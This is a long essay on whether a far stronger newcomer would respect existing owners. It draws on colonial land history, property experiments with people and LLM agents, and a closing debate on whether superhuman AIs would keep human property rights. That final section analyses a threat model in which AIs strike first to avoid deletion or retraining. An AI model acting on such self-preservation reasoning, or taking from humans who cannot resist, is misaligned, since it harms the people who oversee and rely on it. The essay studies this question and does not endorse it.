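In Sugden's account, people come to respect owners because attacking them has gone badly. If the newcomer takes a few fields and nothing bad happens to it, it will learn to take more, and the families will learn to give way. The process that established property among the families would then establish the reverse rule between them and the newcomer. Each side would know what to expect, and there might be no fighting.

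The families might value their fields far more than the newcomer does, but this helps them only if their efforts can affect the outcome. Eswaran and Neary summarize their argument as "What cannot be enforced will not be claimed". Suppose their contest model applies, and each unit of the newcomer's effort achieves as much as a hundred units of the families'. If the families value the land four times as much as the newcomer does, they keep one-sixth of it. To keep half, they would have to value it a hundred times as much.

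Among hamadryas baboons, respect for possession seems to depend on both rank and sex. In an experiment that Gintis describes, researchers gave a low-ranking baboon a can of food for five minutes while a dominant one watched from the next cage, then let the dominant animal in. Dominant males never took the can from other males within half an hour, but they took it from females two-thirds of the time. Dominant females took it from other females half the time. They tended to leave it alone when they were one or two ranks higher and to take it when they were three or more ranks higher.

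The waste of endless swapping wouldn't deter the newcomer, because the families couldn't take the fields back after the first handover. Having a single owner for each field wouldn't help the families either. If there is only one newcomer, the rule "the newcomer gets what it wants" identifies a single winner just as clearly.

A reputation for fighting back deters only those who want to avoid a fight. In Berger and De Silva's model, deterrence fails when fighting does little harm to the fighter, and it does the newcomer none. The newcomer would therefore have no reason to find out which families had fought before. If resistance were a slight nuisance to it, it might find out and, like the visitors in Foley and colleagues' simulation, start with the families who gave way most easily. As hosts, those families couldn't avoid the newcomer by choosing a different visitor.

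Hodgson's point about legitimacy is more promising for the families, because a newcomer that regarded their rules as legitimate might obey them out of obligation, even though nobody could force it to. But Tyler's respondents were obeying the laws of their own society, and Hodgson attributes people's respect for authority partly to an inherited disposition and partly to upbringing. The newcomer would have to acquire that respect in some other way.

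## What colonists did with the land rights they found, 1607–1900

European colonists are the closest human parallel to the newcomer in the valley. They arrived among people who already had rules about land, which the colonists had played no part in making. But they weren't all-powerful at first. The English who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607 often went hungry, and some two centuries passed before their descendants could expect to defeat most of the peoples whose land they wanted. North America's history therefore shows how newcomers treated existing owners as the newcomers grew stronger.

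Indigenous nations in North America had property and not just possession. They recognised boundaries between their territories, and a nation that ignored a boundary risked war. In some nations, families held the same land for generations. Fishing places and beaver ponds could belong to particular people, while bison and deer were common to all.

### Why colonists bought land

Many seventeenth-century colonists bought land from Indians, even though royal charters had already granted it to the colonists. English writers argued for decades about whether the Indians owned it. By the middle of the eighteenth century, British policy was that Indians owned their land until they sold it. Hume wrote in 1751 that Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice towards the Indians, but his own government's official policy at the time was to buy their land.

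In 1763 a royal proclamation banned private purchases of Indian land. Only the Crown could buy it, and it had to do so at a public meeting. The United States adopted a similar rule in 1790. These rules protected Indians from some fraudulent sales, but also left them with only one legal buyer, which probably lowered the price they received.

Buying was also cheaper than fighting. Henry Knox, the first US secretary of war, advised Congress that a small payment could settle a claim that might otherwise lead to much bloodshed and far greater expense. Thomas Jefferson thought in 1792 that a war over a few illegal settlements would cost other citizens a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and he preferred to send soldiers against the settlers. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a pragmatic choice by powers that couldn't defeat the Indians.

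### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the later turn to war with economists' theory of lawsuits. In Truth on the Market's summary, each side decides whether to press its claim or abandon it, and if both press, they must make a deal or fight. Because war is expensive for both, there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting, just as most litigants would rather settle than go to trial.

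Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 80 to the tribe that lives there, and the winner of a war keeps it. The settlers would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c* and the tribe 20.

- Fighting earns the settlers 100*p* − *c* on average, so they will pay up to 100(1 − *p*) + *c* to get the land peacefully.
- Fighting earns the tribe 80(1 − *p*) − 20 on average, so it will accept any higher price.

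| Situation | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, and war costs the settlers 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Settlers have a 90% chance, and war costs them 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Settlers have a 90% chance, and others pay for the war | 10 | 0 |
| Settlers are certain to win, and war costs them nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the last three rows, the tribe would rather leave with nothing than fight. So as colonists grow stronger, they first pay less for land and then have no reason to pay at all.

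War can still break out if the two sides disagree about the odds. If the tribe in the second row wrongly believes it has an even chance, it will want at least 20, and the settlers will still pay up to 30, so they can agree. If the tribe in the third row makes the same mistake, there will be a war, because the settlers will pay only 10.

A standing army could have moved the United States from the second row to the third. Settlers who fought for themselves, or relied on a local militia, bore much of the burden of a war, but when a federal army fought for them, that burden fell on taxpayers. Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers may gain from a war even if the country as a whole loses. The American Conservative cites General William Tecumseh Sherman, who complained in 1866 that he couldn't see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

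Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties ceased.

This fits the theory, but other things changed besides the army. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railways carried settlers into land that Indians had not yet given up. The frontier also reached the Great Plains, where nomadic peoples who followed the bison found it harder to enforce claims to land, which made trade more difficult. Accounts also disagree on when the army replaced the militias. Reason dates the change to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute, a libertarian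 think tank, dates it to 1865.

A count of treaties also can't separate free sales from those made under threat. *Raid or Trade?* deals mainly with the choice between bargaining and battle, whereas *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) covers the violence and coercion that came before the bargaining.

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) describes using a computer to compare the language of about 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by how harsh their terms were. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He found little change in 1871, when Congress ended formal treaty-making. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified.

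That was about twenty years before the earlier of the two dates for the standing army, so the army can't have caused it. The ranking measures what treaties demanded, not what tribes received, but Wood (1992) similarly concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. The government's strength apparently made the bargains worse for tribes first, and the army later helped to replace bargaining with war.

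A treaty also gave less protection if the stronger side didn't keep it. In 1851, more than a hundred nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The US Senate refused to ratify them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that the entire army couldn't have kept miners off the reserved land once digging there became profitable.

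### New Zealand and Australia

Britain recognised Māori ownership in New Zealand in 1840 but had ignored Aboriginal ownership in Australia since 1788. The Australian policy was unusual. In 1768 the British government had secretly told Captain James Cook to take possession of places in inhabited countries only "with the consent of the natives". In the 1780s, when officials wanted somewhere in West Africa to send convicts, an agent arranged to buy an island in the Gambia River from a chief for £7 10s a year. Other leading men disputed the chief's right to sell, so the agent gave them £375 worth of goods as well.

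Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks changed the government's mind about Australia. They reported that it had very few people, and that these people didn't farm, showed no interest in European goods and would probably not resist much. A government committee asked Banks whether the inhabitants could prevent 500 men from settling, and he replied, "Certainly not." In 1787 the government instructed Arthur Phillip, the colony's first governor, to land, protect his people from attack and start cultivating.

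The colonists soon learned that Cook and Banks had been wrong about how many people lived in Australia, and that Aboriginal Australians had property. Bennelong, an Aboriginal man, told the colony's judge that he owned an island near Sydney Cove, that it had been his father's, and that he would leave it to a friend. The judge recognised this as hereditary property. But the law kept treating Australia as *terra nullius*, or land without owners, until 1992.

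In New Zealand, Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which recognised the Māori as owners. The legal historian Stuart Banner compares colonial land policies across the Pacific in *Possessing the Pacific*. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he emphasises how fast settlers arrived, how well Indigenous people had organised politically and, above all, whether they farmed. The Māori did farm, which colonists equated with ownership.

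The importance of farming makes sense if people identify owners by familiar signs. European writers had connected farming with owning land since ancient times, so a British visitor would assume that somebody owned a ploughed field. He might miss the boundaries of a people who moved around their territory to find food.

The Māori were also formidable fighters, so the contrast with Australia doesn't show how much farming mattered apart from military strength. The United States bought land from nomadic nations on the Plains, partly because conquest would have cost more, but it later expelled the Cherokee, who farmed. Farming seems to have helped colonists notice that land had owners, but they respected those owners' rights more reliably when seizing the land would have been expensive.

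Even recognised owners could lose most of their land. In *Possessing the Pacific*, Banner titles his two chapters on New Zealand "Conquest by Contract" and "Conquest by Land Tenure Reform". In the 1860s the colonial government fought several Māori groups and confiscated more than a million hectares, some of which it later returned or paid for. A new court also converted land that kin groups held jointly into titles that settlers could buy more easily. By 1900 the Māori still owned only a small part of the country.

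Still, the treaty made a lasting difference. Some Indigenous peoples around the Pacific now own much more land than others, and some have treaty rights (Legal History Blog 2007, describing Banner's book). These differences go back to choices colonists made in the nineteenth century.

### Why colonists' own titles mattered

Colonists needed to know which of them owned what, and this gave them a stake in whichever land policy they had started with. In the 1680s the English government announced that it would invalidate New England land titles based on purchases from Indians. Many colonists held such titles by then. A group of Boston merchants complained that without these titles "no Man was owner of a Foot of Land in all the Colony," and the government backed down.

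In Australia, every settler's title came from the Crown, which could grant land only if Aboriginal people had never owned it. In 1835 a group led by John Batman bought more than half a million acres near Port Phillip Bay from local tribes, for yearly payments of blankets, knives and other goods. Lord Glenelg, the minister in charge of the colonies, refused to recognise the purchase because doing so would undermine every land title in New South Wales.

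Many colonists and British officials knew by then that the policy was unjust. In 1837 a committee of the House of Commons described people's right to their own soil as "plain and sacred". The Colonial Office had already told the founders of South Australia to respect Aboriginal land. The founders promised to do so "wherever such right may be found to exist", but settled the colony much like the others. Even the critics mostly asked for compensation or reserves, not the return of the land.

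So rules that newcomers make for one another can give them a selfish reason to recognise earlier owners, but the protection is limited. The Boston merchants needed Indians to have owned the land that Indians had already sold, which gave the merchants no reason to let Indians keep the rest.

### The Cherokee, Tasmania, Mexico and India

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from four other cases, which differ mainly in what the newcomers wanted.

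The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. They also went to court. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but the federal government didn't protect them. Prospectors had found gold there, and settlers wanted the land. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without the nation's authority, signed a treaty giving it up, so a simple count of treaties and battles would record this as a treaty. The army then forced most of the other Cherokee to march to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

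Expropriation came closest to total in Tasmania. British colonists arrived in 1803, and in the 1820s their sheep farms spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. The inhabitants fought back, and in 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive them out, but the men captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, whom the government employed to make peace, then persuaded about 200 survivors to move to an island in Bass Strait, where most of them died.

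Historians still argue about how many Aboriginal Tasmanians the colonists killed and whether to call it genocide, but they agree that the survivors lost the island. Their descendants live there today. Robinson sympathised with the survivors and thought colonists owed them some atonement, but he helped to remove them from their land.

Spain left more land with its existing owners in Mexico. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with Indigenous allies who greatly outnumbered his soldiers. The Spaniards looted its treasure, but the Crown mostly rewarded them with tribute and labour from Indigenous towns rather than the towns' land. The towns kept their own officials and could defend their land in Spanish courts. Many nobles kept their estates, and a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma received the tribute of a whole town. Over the next century, however, epidemics killed most of the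 Indigenous population, and Spaniards acquired much of the emptied land by grant, purchase and encroachment.

In India, several hundred princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent when the British left in 1947. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, had annexed several princely states, in some cases by refusing to accept a ruler's adopted heir. Some of the dispossessed joined the great rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and annex no more territory. The British had learned that annexation was dangerous, and they also needed the princes' help to govern. In return, the princes had to accept British control of their foreign relations. This case is about who ruled the land as much as who owned it, so it is weak evidence of how secure an Indian farmer's field was.

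In Mexico and India the newcomers were few, and they wanted tribute, labour or allies that the existing society could provide. In Georgia and Tasmania they wanted the land and had settlers ready to work it. Hartley's model of rulers who live off producers fits Mexico and India, because such rulers lose their income if the producers disappear. The newcomer in the valley can farm for itself, so it is more like the Tasmanian sheep farmers.

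### What taking achieved

Colonists rarely took everything. In Michigan, for example, the US government urged Indigenous communities to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from the payments for land they had given up. The buyers had become owners under the settlers' rules. Demand for land was lower in Michigan than in Georgia, which probably explains why these communities could stay.

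Taking land generally profited those who got it. The parts of the United States that had the most people in 1500 are still densely populated and tend to be wealthy, but most of their residents are now settlers' descendants or later immigrants. It is harder to say whether war was more profitable than purchase. The Independent Institute reports that by the twentieth century the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian land. War saved part of the purchase price but took lives and tax money, and the people who gained were often not the ones who bore those losses.

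Cheating could also provoke a war. The Santee Sioux sold most of their land in Minnesota in 1851, and the government did not pay them as promised. When their crops failed in 1862, they tried to take the land back by force. Hundreds of settlers died, and the government hanged 38 of the Sioux. Much like Grafen's desperadoes, the Sioux had so little left to lose that war seemed worth fighting even though they would probably be defeated.

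There is less evidence that taking from Indigenous people made the settlers' own property insecure. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, and they went on respecting one another's titles. In 1840, soon after the Cherokee removal, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no country loved property more keenly than the United States. The distinction between settlers and Indians was conspicuous enough for settlers to feel safe, though an argument based on Schelling's focal points might predict that one large theft would leave everyone unsure where the taking would stop.

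On the less orderly frontier, squatters settled illegally on both Indian and federal land. In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove them, but their numbers and political influence grew. In 1841 Congress gave them the first right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price. The government had lost some control over its own land, but it responded by changing the law within the existing system of property.

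Europeans could lose their land too. French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, known as Acadians, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. They farmed mainly on salt marshes they had drained, so they took little land that the Mi'kmaq used. In 1755 Britain, which doubted the Acadians' loyalty, began deporting them and seized their farms.

### How far the comparison goes

Colonists had reasons for restraint that the newcomer in the valley lacks. They bought furs from the owners of the land and sometimes depended on them for food. They also had rivals, and an Indian nation could threaten to side with France against Britain. When France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, the nations there lost much of that leverage. Even the Tasmanian colonists had to fear spears and fires. In the earlier calculation, any gain makes taking worthwhile for a newcomer who is completely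 safe, but no colonial power was. The record is therefore better evidence of how newcomers act as they grow stronger than of how they would act with unlimited strength, and it gives little reason to expect weak owners to be secure in either case.

In other ways, colonists may have been worse than a newcomer has to be. Many were poor and had crossed an ocean to get land, and their governments often couldn't control them. Many also despised the people they met. A newcomer that wanted little land, or could restrain all its agents, might behave better even if it were much stronger.

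Colonists and the people they dispossessed could also come to understand one another, though it often took generations. In 1992, in a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders, Australia's High Court ruled that Indigenous people had owned land under their own laws when the British arrived. The ruling did not return land the Crown had already granted to settlers, and it helped only people who had survived and kept a close enough connection with their land to make a claim.

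## Experiments with people and with AI agents, 2002–2026

Colonists differed from the people whose land they wanted in weapons, numbers and upbringing, so we can't tell from history how much a convention of ownership achieves by itself. In a laboratory, an experimenter can make players equal except for the colour of a card, or who holds some tokens, and see whether that one difference settles their disputes.

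### When a colour decides who gives way

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) had 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, play the Hawk–Dove game for money. A Hawk that met a Dove won 2 Australian dollars and the Dove got nothing. Two Doves got 1 dollar each, and two Hawks lost 2 dollars each. In 24 of the 32 sessions, each player first drew a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone. Players kept their colour for the whole session and saw the colour of each opponent.

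Sixteen of the sessions with colours began with 32 rounds of this game. In 15 of them, players of one colour came to play Hawk against players of the other, on average about halfway through. The colours had nothing to do with strength or merit. Fewer pairs fought than in the sessions without colours, and average earnings rose from about 13 cents a round to about 36.

The favoured colour got nearly all the benefit. In theory, players without colours should each average 67 cents a round. Under a colour convention, when the two colours meet, the favoured player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. Colour was therefore a divisive asymmetry in Grafen's sense, since the same people always lost. They accepted this, probably because giving way left them with nothing for that round, while fighting would have lost them $2. They could also still earn money from opponents of their own colour, unlike Grafen's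 landless animals.

The experimenters then added a third choice. If both players picked it, each got $3, but a player who expected the other to pick it could get $4 by playing Hawk. The table covers the last 11 rounds of this second game, in sessions with a colour convention.

| Who met | Both played Hawk | One played Hawk, the other Dove | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favoured players | 51% | 9% | 4% |
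| Two disadvantaged players | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| One of each | 8% | 81% | Under 1% |

The disadvantaged players treated one another far better than the favoured players treated each other. The favoured players were used to winning against the other group, but this evidently didn't help them get along among themselves, where they had no difference in colour to go by.

When the cooperative choice was available from the start, a colour convention developed in only one of eight sessions. An early chance to cooperate may prevent an unequal convention from developing, at least among players who can hurt one another equally.

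In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) produced a similar inequality by changing who met whom. Their players could change strategy at any moment during a 120-second period. When everyone belonged to one population, play settled close to the mixture of Hawk and Dove that theory predicts. When the experimenters matched the same people across two populations, play moved towards one population playing Hawk and the other Dove.

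### Possession, luck and merit

A colour convention can decide who gives way without anyone owning anything. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021) tested possession itself. They believed theirs was the first Hawk–Dove experiment with adults to do so. They divided 474 people in Rome into groups of six, and each person played 30 rounds against randomly chosen members of their group. The prize in each round was 50 tokens, worth €1. A Hawk facing a Dove took all 50, two Doves got 15 each, and two Hawks lost 25 each. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession".

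With these payoffs, players should average 6.25 tokens a round if they ignored any difference between them, and 25 if they followed either the owner's rule or its reverse. Before each round the computer singled out one of the two players, using a different method in each of five versions. In one version, players had a minute to move sliders on a screen to the right positions, and whoever placed more got the tokens. In another, they raced to find a hidden code.

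| How the computer singled out a player | What that player received | How often that player kept the prize without a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Placed more sliders | The tokens | Most often |
| Found the code first | The tokens | About as often |
| Found the code first | Only a colour | About as often |
| Luck | The tokens | Somewhat less often |
| Luck | Only a colour | Clearly less often |

When one player held the tokens, groups never settled on the reverse of the owner's rule. The payoffs favoured neither rule, so this is good evidence that people find the owner's rule more natural. Strength can't explain the result, because both players always faced the same payoffs.

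Possession gained by luck worked less well than possession gained by work, and a colour won in a contest worked about as well as real possession. Players may have thought the winner deserved the prize, or winning may just have made one player stand out. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Fabbri and colleagues found that people who had earned the tokens were more willing to fight for them than people who had received them as a gift, but intruders gave way to both about equally often.

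Random colours led to a convention in Sydney but mostly failed to in Rome, where only one of the 15 groups given them showed a clear one. The most likely reason is that the Sydney players kept their colour, so each had to learn only one way to treat the other side, while in Rome the computer reassigned the colours every round. If this is right, a rule that would have treated everyone equally over time was harder to learn than one that always favoured the same people.

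The students in Rome had also lived with property all their lives. Fabbri and colleagues cite studies in which young children defend their own possessions and respect other people's, but leave open how much of this is innate.

### Theft without police

People usually own things in order to use or trade them, but in most Hawk–Dove experiments players can do neither. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports an experiment in which players could produce and trade items. According to *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015), each of the eight people in a session had a virtual field that produced red and blue items, and a house where items turned into cash. Someone working alone could earn 26 or 30 cents a period, while two people who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

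Players could also take items from other people's fields and houses without penalty, though they had to discover this for themselves. They could discuss the game in a chat room. Only some groups managed to establish property. The successful groups organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone did better without theft, and behaved accordingly. In additional versions, players could protect their goods privately, which tended to make the results worse.

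The instructions described taking only as moving items, but the players called it stealing. Across four related experiments with 480 participants, words such as "steal" and "stolen" appeared 397 times in about 175,000 words of chat, about fifty times their usual frequency in American English. Wilson thinks a rule of property grows out of shared resentment at losing what one already has. The players often expressed resentment in the chat, but they already had the idea of theft before the experiments began. Wilson accepts this, and says the experiments show how people deal with one another on a new frontier, not how property originated.

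People still had to work out what counted as theft. When all eight players were together from the beginning, groups discussed a rule that allowed anyone to take things from a field but not from a house. This rule didn't come up in the other versions.

In a related experiment modelled on whaling, groups of up to six chased circles across a screen. If two people caught the same circle, each got a quarter of its value and half was lost. Groups of civil-minded players readily agreed to leave a circle alone once somebody had a line in it. American whalers had used a different rule for sperm whales, which are harder to hold. A sperm whale belonged to whoever had put a marked harpoon in it. The players didn't reliably adopt this rule when their circles became harder to catch, so making a different rule more useful wasn't enough to change the convention.

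Every successful rule had to work despite people who ignored it. One player kept robbing the others and told them to "stop whining" when they offered to help him earn more. In a whaling session, the players agreed to steal only from the worst offender. This worked because they could reach his goods as easily as he could reach theirs. The families in the valley don't have equal access to the newcomer's goods.

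The ten players in DeScioli and Wilson's virtual world couldn't talk, and their avatars could only attack, smile or walk away, but they still respected the claims of whoever arrived first where food lay in patches. This result is harder to interpret than the one from Rome, because first arrivals may have won by being more determined.

In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) also let people take things from one another, and both sides lost something if a player resisted. Many players took at first but gradually moved to giving and receiving in turn, though the instructions hadn't suggested it. Their supplies rose and fell at different times, so each could expect to need the others. The newcomer in the valley never runs short, so it wouldn't have that reason to stop taking.

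### New arrivals and unequal power

Kimbrough and colleagues introduced strangers into established groups. They started players in pairs, then without warning merged two pairs into a group of four, and later two fours into a group of eight. Possession was harder to secure when eight strangers started together than when groups grew in this way. A rule that begins among a few people can therefore survive the arrival of more, but these newcomers were no stronger than the other players and had as much to gain from trade.

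People's past experience also affects how they deal with each other later. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found that players who had lived with unenforced property rights were worse at developing long-distance trade afterwards. In *Insiders, Outsiders, and the Adaptability of Informal Rules to Ecological Shocks* (2013), Kimbrough and Wilson found that geography divided players into rival camps, and the rivalry made it harder for them to adapt their rules when conditions changed.

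In these experiments, the closest parallel to the newcomer's strength is the power of a group over one person. *The logic of costly punishment reversed* (Hugh-Jones and Perroni, 2017) starts from the observation that robbing someone can be safe and profitable if enough people join in. Suppose a victim loses 10 and 2 of that is wasted, which leaves 8 for a lone robber or 2 each for four. If the robbery succeeds only when four people pick the same victim, they have to agree on whom to rob, and anyone who looks different is an easy choice.

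In one experiment, people decided how much to pay into a common fund and then whether to rob somebody. When players could rob without help, they did so more often and paid less into the fund. They also targeted people who differed from the rest of their group in some trivial, visible way. The rise in robbery when it was easier is a bad sign for the families, though almost anyone in this game could be robber or victim.

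Other experiments are more encouraging. Fabbri and colleagues cite games in which one player may take another's money and the victim can do nothing about it. Players who could take everything still respect property to some extent, which many economists would not expect. Self-interest can't explain this restraint, so it must come from habit or conscience. But Fabbri and colleagues also cite a finding that most people in Hawk–Dove games show no concern for the other player's earnings, so a weak owner couldn't count on such restraint.

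The Rome experiment provides little evidence about strong intruders, because both sides had even odds in a fight. The payoffs from fighting amounted to an even chance of winning 50 tokens or losing 100. By the earlier calculation, an intruder facing a determined owner would do better to attack once its chance of winning passed 100/150, or two-thirds. Nobody in Rome had such a chance, so the results don't show how many people would have kept giving way if they had.

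### Naming conventions among AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models, AI systems that learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing. Several copies of a model can play a game as separate agents. Each receives a description of the game and replies with its choice.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 agents in each population. A program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents could see their last five encounters but weren't told that they belonged to a group.

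With each of the four models tested, the whole population ended up using one name. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. In one test with only two names, an agent repeated its first choice 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Local successes therefore spread until every agent used the same name. Lewis's account of precedent describes much the same process, which evidently can occur without human players.

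The agents had some preferences before they interacted. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, they strongly favoured A, and their populations settled on it. Other preferences appeared only through interaction. When agents were offered two names, they at first picked each about equally often. By their third encounter they responded differently to the two names, and populations then tended to settle on the same one. Testing a single agent therefore may not reveal which convention a population will adopt.

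Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established names by adding agents that always used an alternative. All the other agents switched once there were enough of these committed agents, but mostly kept the old name when there were fewer. The share needed varied with the model and the name. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about 25 per cent of the group.

A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used.

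- If 25 per cent of the population are committed to the new name, about 10 per cent of the others will have met a majority using it, and will switch. The new name's share rises to 33 per cent, which leads about 20 per cent of the others to use it, and so on until everyone does.
- If 15 per cent are committed, only about 3 per cent of the others switch at first, and the new name's share stops rising at about 20 per cent.

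A committed minority succeeds because the other agents lose points when they fail to match it. The game resembles choosing a side of the road, in that no agent has to give up anything it wants. The families could insist on their rule forever without changing the behavior of a newcomer that lost nothing by ignoring them. But if many AI agents respected human property mainly because other agents did, enough agents committed to taking it might change what the rest did.

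*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) puts agents and people in the same groups. In each of 40 rounds, two players see the same picture and each describes it in a sentence. The more alike their sentences are, the more both earn. Some agents receive extra instructions, for example to prioritize matching their partner. AI systems do join an established human group here, but again everyone benefits from agreement.

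### AI agents when interests conflict

*M3-BENCH* (2026) tests language models in games that include Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Chicken has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game. People got 82 on the first of the benchmark's three scores for Chicken, and eight of the ten models did better. People got 85 on the third, and nine of the models did worse. Neither driver owns the road, so these scores don't show whether an agent would give way to an owner.

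Agents may also behave differently when more is at stake. In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same amount does not change the stable share of Hawks. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that as stakes rose, most of the models, with the exception of GPT, moved further from four simple textbook strategies. Two models could also cooperate equally often while following different rules, so a good record in a low-stakes game is weak evidence of how a model will behave when stakes are high.

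The language of the instructions also affects cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents with Vietnamese instructions were the most likely to cooperate unconditionally. In a comparison across several models, agents with Arabic instructions were the most likely never to cooperate. The paper suggests that each language evokes norms from the models' training text. This could plausibly explain some of the differences, but a model may also understand the game less well in some languages.

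None of these studies tests whether AI agents respect ownership, but the Rome experiment would be easy to adapt. One agent could receive tokens through luck or work while another received only a colour. The experimenter could describe the game in unfamiliar words so that the agents wouldn't recognise it as a story about theft. Raising the intruder's chance of winning above two-thirds would then show whether the agents still held back when taking was the better strategy.

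### What agents might learn from human text

Language models could respect property without having had to invent it. People constantly write about things whose owners are absent, such as a parked bicycle or a house left empty over a holiday. A model that learns to predict this writing will learn what people expect of a passer-by. It might then follow the convention out of habit and see theft in a new situation, much as Wilson's players did when they saw someone moving coloured items.

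The agents favored the letter A, which shows that a model can bring a preference into a game that gives it no reason for one. A model could learn to respect property from human writing, but that writing also describes looting, conquest and governments seizing land, often approvingly. The model could therefore also learn the exceptions that powerful people have made for themselves, as Hume's Europeans did with the Indians.

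Experiments among equals can't show which of these lessons an agent has learned. In the Rome game, an intruder that gives way may respect the owner, or it may only want to avoid losing 25 tokens. Both motives lead to the same choice until the intruder is strong enough to take the tokens safely. An agent that respected owners might still give way then, but one that had only been avoiding the loss would take the tokens.

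## Would far stronger AIs keep human property rights? The debate, 2009–2026

Experiments haven't yet shown how AI agents treat owners who can't resist them, so writers on AI have argued about it from theory and history. Most consider many AIs that have to deal with one another, rather than a single newcomer like the one in the valley. They disagree about whether the presence of many AIs would make human owners safer.

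### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about what future robots value than about whether they keep the law. He thinks that once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell. They look for people they like, low prices and neighbours who won't rob them, and they don't much care whether the locals share their values. If the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

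The comparison leaves out that the neighbours behave because they expect to grow old themselves and because they have police. Hanson doesn't explain why robots would keep applying one law to everybody.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, and argues that this commitment can last without kindness. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over most of the enforcers before one of them reports him, and those he approaches risk punishment even for keeping quiet. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, so many who could join the first have reason to fear becoming victims of the second.

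This protection requires many powerful parties. An AI stronger than everyone else combined would have no enforcers to fear, and three AIs that together held half the world's power could conspire more easily than a million could. But if there are many powerful parties and they are divided, human weakness matters much less.

An obvious line between humans and AIs would undermine both supports. Each AI would expect the others to take its side against humans, and robbing humans would look like a special case that threatened no AI. The essay therefore favours a wide variety of robots and robot–human mixtures, with trade and friendship between them and the same laws for humans and AIs.

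### How trade might prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their argument on trade. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it whenever a more obedient one would be more useful. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do humans who foresee this. The table lists the AIs' payoff first.

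| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans could then exploit the AIs without destroying them. The AIs would accept this only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would choose it only if they kept more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. If humans have 5,000 to divide, they can give the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500. If they have only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. The AIs would also doubt that humans would honour the right when doing so meant giving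 up so much.

Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a new vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

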